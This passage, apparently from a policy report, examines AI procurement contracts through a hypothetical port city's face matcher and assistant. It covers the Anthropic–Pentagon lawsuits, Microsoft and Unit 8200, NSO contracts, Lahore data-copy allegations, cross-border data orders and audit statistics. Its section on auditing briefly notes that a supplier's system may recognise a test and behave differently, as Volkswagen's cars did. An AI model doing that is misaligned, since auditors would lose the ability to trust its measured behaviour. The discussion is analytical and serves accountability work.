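The best argument for letting the supplier decide is that it knows where its system fails, and that the law may not yet cover what the system makes possible. Two American civil-liberties groups argued in a court brief that existing law doesn't adequately protect people from AI tools that search the huge amounts of data government agencies already hold (ACLU and CDT, 2026). An officer may lawfully watch a public square, but few legislatures had in mind software that watches every square at once. A supplier can immediately refuse to help, while a new law may take years.

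The supplier is unelected and can rewrite its usage policy whenever its commercial interests change. If a vague policy lets it suspend customers at its own discretion, it can also use the threat of suspension to get a better price.

The buyer's claim to decide rests on accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. The same reasoning applies to a city's police, with less at stake. But "lawful" is a weak limit on the buyer, because governments interpret the law and some write it to suit themselves. If the port city's national law does not address face matching, a contract for "any lawful use" probably allows the search for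 the strike's organisers.

If one supplier turns down a harmful sale, a competitor may take it, but an exporting state can bind all its firms at once. It may also protect residents of the buying country when their own government won't. However, the exporting state has its own foreign policy, in which the buyer has no say.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest public record of a dispute over permitted use comes from two lawsuits between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*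 (2026).

Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed more than its commercial policy, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify a target and attack it by itself. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because the Pentagon and its contractors ran the model and Anthropic could not see their requests, alter the model or shut it down.

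In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

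The Pentagon objected to the company having any say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. If that account is right, the proposal was a poor one for a buyer at war. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

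On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Around the same time an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

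Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that the company is both a danger and indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

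The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new draft of the contract, but the two sides never signed it.

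Anthropic told the court it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. That would be at least ten times the contract's maximum value, which explains why the company sued over the designation rather than the loss of the Pentagon as a customer.

### Two courts, two laws

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently and send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, which it did on the same day in March.

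The 2010 law in Lin's case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and relied instead on a loss of trust.

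Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, apart from the dispute over restrictions, praised Claude. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument reached the press. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin pointed out that the government also said Anthropic could covertly change its models regardless of the contract's terms, so accepting the term would not have removed the risk. She also found that the government should have heard the company before punishing it. She set the measures aside but stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

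The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its function. On 25 September 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The question about the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

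Anthropic answered that it had no remote off switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but thought them irrelevant. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the judges worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. They held that it is for the president and the secretary to balance such risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

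On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had later had a chance to respond and had failed to change Hegseth's mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion and deception. A contractor that openly enforces restrictions does neither. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

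The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The judges disagree about why the Pentagon acted, which is hard to settle because Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism came in the same statement. Lin could cite the timing and the posts in which Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and Trump called it "woke". The majority could cite Hegseth's ultimatum, which named the contract term and a deadline for accepting it.

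The majority is right that a developer's choices reach the buyer through every new version, whatever the contract says. That is also true of developers that accept any lawful use, so a term allowing any lawful use gives the buyer less control than it appears to. A defender of the ruling could answer that a company that has announced what it will refuse is more likely to train those refusals into its next model. The one test of this in the record doesn't clearly support either side. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to remove the problem.

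On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary even though the record of Congress's debates points to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

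The ruling could also affect other suppliers. The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) points to more uncertainty for contractors, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests they may become more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon. The public would then be less likely to learn about terms like "any lawful use", which it learned of largely because one supplier objected.

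### What other AI companies accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026). OpenAI published some of the wording, which lets the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes but doesn't let the models independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, the two sides added a sentence barring the intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept its models on cloud servers, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved.

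OpenAI's weapons clause restricts less than Anthropic's did. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require that a person approve each attack. OpenAI said its contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limit. Amodei, who runs a competing company, called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

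On paper, OpenAI gave up some of its say over how its system is used, but it kept more control in practice because it runs the safety software itself. Software that a vendor controls and that can refuse a task might also count as a supply chain risk under the D.C. Circuit's definition if a future secretary distrusted the vendor.

Google's terms appear to lean further towards the buyer. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to classified use of its AI for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. A court could read the statement of intended use as evidence of what the parties hoped for, but without a right to act on it, Google could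 enforce little.

These terms would have different effects during the port city's strike. Under a ban like Anthropic's on mass surveillance, the supplier could object, and the two sides would argue over whether following forty organisers counts as "mass". Under OpenAI's wording, the lawyers would check the national surveillance law as it stood when the city signed. Under Google's, the city would probably go ahead with the surveillance.

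### How Microsoft found a breach

The Anthropic dispute concerned uses that had not happened, whereas a Microsoft customer had apparently already broken the company's terms. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. The report drew on leaked documents and interviews with people at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence.

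Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. A few months before the Guardian's report, the company reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products and announced that it had found no evidence of a breach. After the report, it hired outside lawyers for a second review. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said this review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft switched off the storage and AI services concerned and kept its other contracts with the military, including those for cybersecurity.

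Microsoft relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, because its privacy commitments forbid it from opening the customer's files. A supplier can therefore check some things about use without reading a customer's data. For example, if a police force buys storage for a few thousand photographs and fills it with millions of hours of audio, the supplier can tell from the amount of data that the storage is being used for something else. But Microsoft also had its business records during its first review, and it acted only after journalists told it what to look for.

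Enforcement was also slow enough for the customer to prepare. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The unit lost a supplier, but the ban probably did little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded. The main argument for having a state set such limits is that a customer can escape one company's terms by switching suppliers.

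### Spyware contracts

Sellers of spyware, software that secretly takes over phones, have long said that their contracts prevent abuse. The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, which can extract everything on a phone. When WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, in a case WhatsApp later won, NSO said its customers were "contractually prohibited" from targeting people except to investigate serious crime or prevent terrorism.

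WhatsApp had attached one of those contracts to its lawsuit. VICE read the agreement, which NSO made in 2015 for Ghana's National Communications Authority. It licenses the authority to use the system for its own internal use "and for the purpose that it is intended for". Pegasus is intended for breaking into phones, so the clause permits its use on any phone. The agreement requires the authority to obtain all the permits it needs, and it sends disputes to Ghanaian courts under Ghanaian law. The word "terrorism" appears only in a clause that excuses NSO if events such as a terrorist attack prevent it from fulfilling the contract.

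NSO told VICE that all its contracts with actual customers limit use to preventing crime and terrorism, and that any other use is grounds for termination. It did not identify such a clause in the Ghana contract. A separate agreement may have contained one, and NSO's later contracts may be stricter, since it adopted a human-rights policy in 2019. Even so, this contract shows that a purpose clause restricts little when it defines the permitted use by what the product does. A clause allowing the port city to use its matcher "for face recognition" would have the same defect.

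A much more precise contract failed in a different way. On 8 November 2021 an American affiliate of NSO agreed to give the US government access to Landmark, a tool that locates a phone from its number. The New York Times reviewed the contract and revealed it in 2023. It specifically allowed the government to test and use the tool against targets of its choice in Mexico. It also allowed tracking of numbers in the United States, though the newspaper found no evidence that this had happened. Customers paid for a set number of queries each month, and two people told the newspaper that there had been thousands in Mexico.

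The Biden administration had put NSO on a trade blacklist five days before the signing. The named buyer, "Cleopatra Holdings", was a cover name for Riva Networks, a small New Jersey contractor whose chief executive signed under a false name. White House officials said they knew nothing about the deal. The FBI was asked to find out which agency was behind it, and the Times reported a few months later that it had discovered the contractor was working for the FBI itself. The FBI said that Riva had misled it about the tool and that the bureau had ended the contract.

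The contract specified where the tool could be used, but nobody with the authority to approve that use seems to have done so knowingly. A list of permitted uses protects the public only if it also records who agreed to it.

### Limits set by the exporting state

Israel requires its companies to hold a defence ministry licence to export spyware. After revelations about Pegasus in 2021, it reportedly cut the list of countries to which firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37. It also rewrote the declaration that a buying government must sign, which now commits the buyer to using the system only to investigate and prevent terrorism and serious crime. Serious crime means offences punishable by at least six years in prison, and expressing an opinion or criticising the state doesn't count by itself. If the buyer breaks the promise, Israel may restrict or disconnect the system.

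This clause is better than the one in Ghana's contract because it defines its terms, excludes the most likely abuse and attaches a consequence. Its weak point is enforcement, because the buyer's courts decide which crimes carry six years in prison. A government that punishes "insulting the president" with a seven-year sentence could argue that it is investigating a serious crime, though the exclusion for opinions should defeat that argument if Israel chose to enforce the exclusion.

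Israel has also limited buyers' targets for its own reasons. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Estonia had made a large down payment on a $30 million deal for Pegasus, intending to use it against Russian phones. A Russian official then complained to Israel, which wanted good relations with Moscow, and the defence ministry blocked Estonia from using Pegasus on any Russian number. Estonia had apparently not secured a promise that it could use the tool this way.

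An exporting state's limits on how a system may be used can protect the buyer's residents or rule out the very use the buyer wants it for. Either way, the buyer needs to know the limits before it pays.

### Terms for the port city

The contract should list what the city may do with the matcher and prohibit everything else until somebody approves it. The list should describe acts that a judge could recognise. For example, it might let the police search for people wanted under an arrest warrant for an offence carrying at least five years in prison, and for missing children whose parents have agreed. The contract should also name uses that are always forbidden, such as identifying people because they attended a demonstration or belong to a union. Under these terms, searching for the strike's organisers is a breach unless a court has issued warrants for them, whether or not forty people count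 as a "mass".

A list of permitted uses will leave out some that turn out to be valuable, so it needs a procedure for additions and a named person or body to run it. In the port city, that body should be a committee of the elected council that publishes its decisions and reasons. The police should not approve their own requests. The supplier should not approve them either, for the reason the Pentagon gave, but it should be able to object within a fixed time if a new use breaks its usage policy or if tests show that the system isn't accurate enough for it. In an emergency, a duty judge could approve a search for 48 hours. This would have partly answered Michael's complaint about telephoning a company in the middle of an operation, because the call would go to a public official instead.

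The contract should include the supplier's usage policy as it stood on the day of signing, and later versions should apply only if the city accepts them. Otherwise the supplier can add a restriction in the third year and offer to waive it for a fee. Before awarding the contract, the city should also ask every bidder to disclose the conditions on its export licence. If the exporting state later narrows the licence, the supplier should refund the part of the price that covered the lost use. Bidders will charge more for carrying this risk, but they can judge better than the city how their own government is likely to behave.

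Some suppliers will refuse to sell on these terms, or will insist on a prohibition of their own. The city can accept such a prohibition if it is precise and fits the city's purposes. The port city, for example, loses nothing if a developer won't let its matcher guide weapons. If the city can't accept the prohibition, both sides do best not to sign. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have parted before signing, with no designation and no lawsuit.

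Finally, the contract should say how a supplier may stop the service over an alleged misuse. A reasonable rule would require the supplier to give 30 days' written notice with reasons, during which the city can respond, correct the problem or ask an independent expert to decide. The supplier should suspend only the disputed use. At the higher of the two thresholds the city considered, the matcher finds about 150 listed people a day, so if the supplier cut off the whole system for 30 days over the strike, the city would miss about 4,500 sightings, nearly all unrelated to the organisers.

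A police force that is abusing the system could spend the 30-day notice period deleting the evidence, as Unit 8200's quick removal of its recordings suggests. To guard against this, the contract can require the city to preserve all records of searches from the moment it receives the notice. It can also let the supplier suspend a use immediately when a court orders it or when the alleged misuse puts someone in physical danger. The supplier would have to justify an immediate suspension to the expert within a few days and, if it was wrong, repay the fees, which are about 27,000 a day for the whole system.

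If the city buys through a reseller, the developer could still enforce its own policy and cut off access. The tender should therefore also require the developer to sign an undertaking that it accepts the list, the procedure for additions and the notice period.

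## Controlling where the data goes

The port city's list of permitted uses protects residents only while the city controls the data. If a laboratory abroad keeps a copy of the watch list, the supplier's staff could search it on anyone's behalf, and the council's committee would never know. A foreign government could also search it if it had the power to make the supplier hand the copy over. The contract therefore has to specify where each kind of data may go, and the city needs a way to find out whether any went elsewhere.

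### Six flows to trace

Camera images are the obvious data in a face-matching system, but the city has at least five other flows to follow.

| Flow | In the port city | Contract term | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera images, the watch list, residents' questions to the assistant | A list of permitted places and recipients | Compare the network's record of outgoing connections with the list |
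| Outputs | Alerts, similarity scores, the assistant's write-ups | The supplier keeps none after delivery | Ask the supplier for everything it holds on a planted person |
| Logs | Who searched for whom, and the text of each request | No logs outside the city, or a fixed deletion date | Look for a planted entry after that date |
| Support files | Screenshots and error reports for the supplier's engineers | The city removes faces and names before sending | Open a sample of the files sent |
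| Copies for testing | A second system in the supplier's laboratory | Invented data only, unless a named official signs | Inspect the laboratory and search for a planted person |
| Training data | Images and officers' corrections that could improve the product | No training on the data or on anything derived from it | Question later versions about planted facts |

A planted person is a made-up record that exists only in the city's system. If the record turns up in the supplier's laboratory, it must have come from the city. This check can prove a breach but can't rule one out, because the supplier may have copied only part of the data or hidden the copy.

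The contract should define "data" to include the lists of numbers that the matcher computes from faces. A supplier could delete every photograph and still use those numbers to recognise the same people. The lists are also easy to move because they are small. If each has 512 four-byte numbers, the lists for 10,000 wanted people take up about 20 megabytes, roughly as much as a few phone photographs.

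Logs matter most for the language-model assistant, because residents may type anything into it. A promise to delete logs is weaker than a promise not to keep them, because a court can block the deletion. In May 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers whose agreements required it to store nothing.

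### The Lahore Safe City

The best-known dispute over a test copy concerns a network of police cameras and sensors that Lahore, Pakistan, announced in 2016 after a series of bombings. Huawei won the work with a bid of $150 million and hired a small Californian company, Business Efficiency Solutions (BES), to write software for the network. In August 2021 BES sued Huawei in a federal court in California, mainly alleging that Huawei had stolen its trade secrets.

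The lawsuit's most serious allegation concerns a police database that combined national identity, tax, foreigner registration and criminal records. BES says that in 2017 Huawei told BES to install a duplicate in Suzhou, China. Daily Times' *Huawei accused of stealing sensitive Safe City project data in Pakistan* (2021) quotes the complaint as saying that this was "not merely for testing purposes" but gave full access to the Lahore data. BES asked Huawei to get written approval from the Pakistani command centre first. It says Huawei called approval unnecessary for a test, threatened to withhold payment, and later said that Pakistan had agreed, while refusing to show proof. BES then built the duplicate.

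The email asking for approval is attached to the lawsuit, according to a Wall Street Journal report that ProPakistani carried. The email shows that BES worried about moving the technology abroad, but it does not show what Huawei did with the duplicate.

Huawei acknowledged that it had set up a separate version of the system in China. It said this was a test version, "physically isolated from the customer's live network", which made it impossible to extract data from that network. A security specialist at the defence company BAE Systems told the newspaper that suppliers often build duplicates for testing, but that a duplicate should not be connected to the real system. Both sides agree that a second system existed, but disagree about whether it was connected to Lahore. Huawei's answer does not rule out that someone loaded real records, or even a full copy of the database, onto the test system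 by other means, such as a disk.

The Punjab Safe Cities Authority, which runs the Lahore system, asked Huawei for an explanation and subjected the company to what it called a data security check. Its chief operating officer, Kamran Khan, said the authority had found no evidence of data theft and a third-party audit had found no breach, according to Dawn's *Huawei denies allegations of spying in Pakistan* (2021). He added that the authority had its own firewall and that Huawei had access only to the cameras. The last claim is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same report that Huawei had to supply software for the authority's data bank.

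These findings count slightly in Huawei's favour. Khan spoke within days of the lawsuit, while his teams were still looking, and four years after the alleged copying. Unless the authority had kept its network records from 2017, an audit could have missed a transfer made that year. The authority also depended on Huawei. In June 2023 it was relying on the company to repair its broken cameras, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese firm to repair PSCA cameras* (2023). BES also had reason to make the strongest claim it could, since it was no longer operating and said Huawei owed it money.

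The lawsuit was still ongoing in September 2022, according to Biometric Update, and its outcome does not seem to have been publicly reported since. The two companies were also in dispute over their contracts in Pakistan, where Huawei had begun arbitration in 2018. No court is known to have decided whether any data left Lahore.

An earlier episode in the same project is better established. Huawei had put Wi-Fi cards behind other equipment in 1,800 camera cabinets. Project staff found them, and in 2017 the authority told Huawei to remove them because they could be misused, according to a BBC report that Citinewsroom carried. The authority said Huawei had mentioned the cards in its bidding documents, though a source on the project called the reference obscure.

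Huawei called the matter a misunderstanding and said the cards provided diagnostic information. Engineers could have used them to find faults without opening a cabinet. But one source said that Huawei never supplied an app for doing this, and that staff could already manage the cabinets over the main network. There is no evidence that the cards created a vulnerability, but Huawei promptly removed them and nobody tested them first. They could still have affected the authority's defences, because a firewall on the main network does not monitor traffic that leaves a cabinet by radio.

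Both episodes suggest terms that the port city could easily add. It can require bidders to list every device that can send data, including radios, on a single signed page, and treat any unlisted device as a breach. It can also require a named official to send approval for any copy of the data outside the city directly to whoever will make it. BES depended on Huawei for payment and had to ask for approval through it, even though Huawei was pressing BES to build the duplicate. The flow-down clause, which binds subcontractors to the same terms as the supplier, should let them report a problem directly to the city without losing their fees.

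### When a government demands the data

Even a supplier that intends to keep its promises may receive a legal order to break them. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 lets US authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, even if the companies store it abroad. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland.

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to the US government without the French authorities' consent. He replied that he couldn't guarantee this under oath, but that it had never happened. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he explained that Microsoft can refuse only formally unfounded requests and must comply with the rest. It also has to ask the American authorities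 for permission before it tells the customer about a request.

The president of Microsoft France, Corine de Bilbao, however, testified to a National Assembly inquiry in May 2026 that the Act allows no automatic or bulk access. To obtain the content of a customer's files, American investigators must persuade a judge that it probably contains evidence of a serious crime. She swore that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). She pointed out that the EU adopted a similar law in 2023 that lets a member state order a cloud company to produce evidence wherever it is stored. A European supplier therefore exposes the port city to European orders instead of American ones.

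Her account is fair on criminal investigations but leaves out intelligence gathering. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to let American agencies require companies to hand over foreigners' communications without a warrant for each person. De Bilbao also said that Microsoft's European contracts commit it to respect EU law without exception. EU data protection law restricts transfers made only because a foreign court ordered them, so Microsoft could face conflicting obligations. Carniaux's answer suggests that a valid American order would prevail.

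China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they know of it secret. Lawyers acting for Huawei told the US telecoms regulator in 2018 that the law does not let the state order companies to build backdoors. Critics reply that the wording matters less than whether a Chinese company could refuse an order, and that it would have no independent court to appeal to. No order under the law appears to be public, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the law requires secrecy.

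Even a port city's watch list would show a foreign intelligence service which of its own agents the local police had noticed.

If the data is stored in the city's own country, local courts and regulators can reach it, and no foreign state can seize it by entering a data centre at home, as China could with a copy in Suzhou. But a foreign state can still order a company to hand over the data if the company can retrieve it from abroad. The port city should therefore ask every bidder which companies can read the data, and which states' laws bind those companies and their owners. Asking only about the firm that signs the contract could miss a foreign supplier. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft doesn't bid for French public contracts itself but leaves this to resellers and other partners, and a French reseller could truthfully say that American law doesn't apply to it.

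France has tried to use American cloud technology without American control. Bleu, created by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's cloud software, and S3NS, controlled by the defence company Thales, runs Google's. Google told the National Assembly inquiry that it has only an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto. If so, a CLOUD Act order to Google would go to a company that holds none of the customers' data. This protects the data much better than local storage alone, although the French operator still depends on the American developer for its software.

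Buyers have to choose a host early. France hosted its national health data platform with Microsoft for what was supposed to be two years. Six years after the platform began, its move to another host still seemed distant, according to the Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*. The health ministry said that only Microsoft met all its requirements, but documents given to the inquiry suggested that a French host met the security requirements and would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. The inquiry concluded that moving now would cost far more than starting with a protected host would have.

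### Safeguards when the system must read the data

Suppliers mention encryption more than any other safeguard. Microsoft offers European customers a cloud in which they fully control the encryption, according to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. If the port city holds the only key to last year's alerts, a supplier ordered to hand them over can provide only scrambled files. The city can also make those files useless by destroying the key when the contract ends.

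If the assistant runs on the supplier's servers, however, each question normally has to be in readable form while the model processes it, no matter who holds the key to the archive. A dishonest engineer could copy it then, or the supplier could be ordered to. Some processors reduce this risk by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected part of the chip. The city then has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways into such chips. Computing directly on encrypted data is also possible, but for large language models it has been far too slow for everyday use.

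If a city runs the system on its own machines instead of the supplier's servers, an order to the supplier yields no data unless some has left by another route, such as a support file or an engineer's remote login. Local hosting doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere, as in Lahore, where the live system was already in the city and the dispute concerned a duplicate. The city also needs its own staff and computers, and not every developer will release its model. Google and Microsoft both told the National Assembly inquiry that they offer AI on fully disconnected systems, so there is more choice than there used to be. A disconnected system is safer but harder to maintain, because someone has to carry in every security fix by hand.

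If the system stays connected, the city can monitor what it sends out. It should block every destination that isn't on the approved list and investigate unusual volumes. This works well against bulk copying, because a million faces, one day's worth, would take up about 2 gigabytes even as lists of numbers, and much more as video. It is much less effective against theft of the watch list, because the 20 megabytes describing 10,000 people could be hidden in a single day's encrypted diagnostic reports if those reports amount to 50 megabytes. The city should therefore require diagnostic reports in a form its own staff can read, and cap their size. Monitoring shows little when an assistant runs on the supplier's servers, because the questions are supposed to be sent there.

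A ban on training is the hardest promise to check. De Bilbao said Microsoft commits in its contracts not to use public-sector customers' data for advertising or to derive information from it for commercial purposes. A supplier bound by similar wording could argue that it may still use the data to improve its product, so the port city's clause should name training, testing and product improvement, and cover officers' corrections as well as images. The city can plant a few invented facts in its data, such as a ferry that doesn't exist, and ask later versions of the assistant about them. But a model often can't repeat something it saw once, so failing to mention the ferry is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the data. Deleting the files doesn't undo training that has already happened.

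A total ban also has a drawback, because the matcher might make fewer errors on the quays at night if it learned from images taken there. The city could allow that training on its own machines but forbid the supplier to take the retrained matcher away.

The best combination differs between the port city's two systems. The matcher can run on the city's machines, with outgoing traffic restricted to readable diagnostics. If the assistant has to run elsewhere, the city can limit what it reads. To write up an alert, the assistant needs the camera, the time, the similarity score and the type of offence, and the city's own software can add the suspect's name afterwards. Removing personal details from residents' questions is harder, because people include their names, addresses and illnesses. For those questions, the city would need either to run the assistant on its own machines or to use a supplier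 that keeps no logs, and it would largely have to trust the supplier's claim that it keeps none.

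## Testing the system before payment and auditing it in use

The port city may have to trust that its supplier deletes logs, but it can measure the system's accuracy itself if the contract gives it the means. The acceptance test takes place once, before the city pays. An audit right, a contractual right to inspect and test a system, its records and its supplier, should last as long as the contract.

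### What each level of access reveals

| What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: the auditor submits photographs and sees the alerts | Error rates on those photographs, for each group of people | Why the errors happen, and what officers do with alerts |
| Logs and documents | The threshold in use, the version running, officers' decisions, the supplier's own test results | Anything that nobody wrote down |
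| The model itself | Scores below the threshold, hidden functions, whether the installed model is the one that passed | How the police use it, and often what data it learned from |

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) cites Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argue that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. They argue that auditors also need access to the model and "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built the system and how the buyer uses it. One reason is that a supplier may prepare its system for a test the system can recognise, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that ran cleaner when their software detected a laboratory emissions test.

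How much access an auditor needs depends on the system. A face matcher's most important faults are its errors, which an auditor can measure from its outputs. Reading the model's parameters would not reveal its error rate, but having a copy would let the auditor run large tests without showing the supplier the photographs. Auditing the language-model assistant requires deeper access, because no auditor can try every question and the assistant's standing instructions and filters can't be seen from outside.

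### How many faces a test needs

Suppose the port city runs the matcher at its higher threshold, where the false positive rate is 0.01%, and wants to know whether the rate for one ethnic group is really 0.02%. Even a fair system will produce slightly different counts for two groups by luck. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of mistaking luck for a real difference (95% confidence) and a 20% risk of missing a real one (80% power). The number of unlisted faces needed from each group is then about

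*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false positive rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that confidence and power. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, this comes to 7.84 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.00000001, or about 235,000 faces per group. Even a test of that size would typically yield only about 24 false alerts in one group and 47 in the other.

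A supplier's demonstration is too small to measure these rates. If 2,000 people who weren't on the watchlist walked past the camera, the chance of no false alerts would be 82% at the lower rate and 67% at the higher one. A demonstration without false alerts is therefore almost no evidence about the rate for either group.

The city's cameras scan 1,000,000 faces a day, so a group that makes up 5% of passers-by supplies 235,000 faces in under five days. The acceptance test could include a 30-day trial in which the software runs but officers ignore its alerts. That would be long enough to test any group that makes up at least 0.8% of passers-by. The city could withhold the first quarter's payment of 2.5 million until the trial is over.

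The system should log each alert's image, score, threshold, camera and software version, along with a reviewer's verdict on whether the alert was correct, so that the city can count false alerts by group. The city also needs to know how many people from each group walked past, but a system that respects privacy deletes their faces at once. An auditor could instead take a random sample of 10,000 faces, have reviewers note each person's apparent group, and keep only the totals. If a group makes up 5% of that sample, its true share is very probably between 4.6% and 5.4%. Reviewers will sometimes guess wrong, and some residents will object to being classified, but without these totals the city cannot tell which groups the system treats worse.

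The figure of 235,000 is a minimum because the formula treats every face as a new person, but the same dockers pass the same cameras every morning. The auditor should therefore count the different people flagged as well as the alerts, and lengthen the trial if a few people account for most of the alerts.

The logs won't show whom the system missed, because a listed person who passes unnoticed triggers no alert. To measure misses, the city can add volunteers' photographs to a test list and have the volunteers walk past the cameras. With about 450 volunteers, it could measure a detection rate of 75% to within about 4 percentage points. Comparing detection rates between groups would take at least that many volunteers from each group.

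### Bridges v South Wales Police

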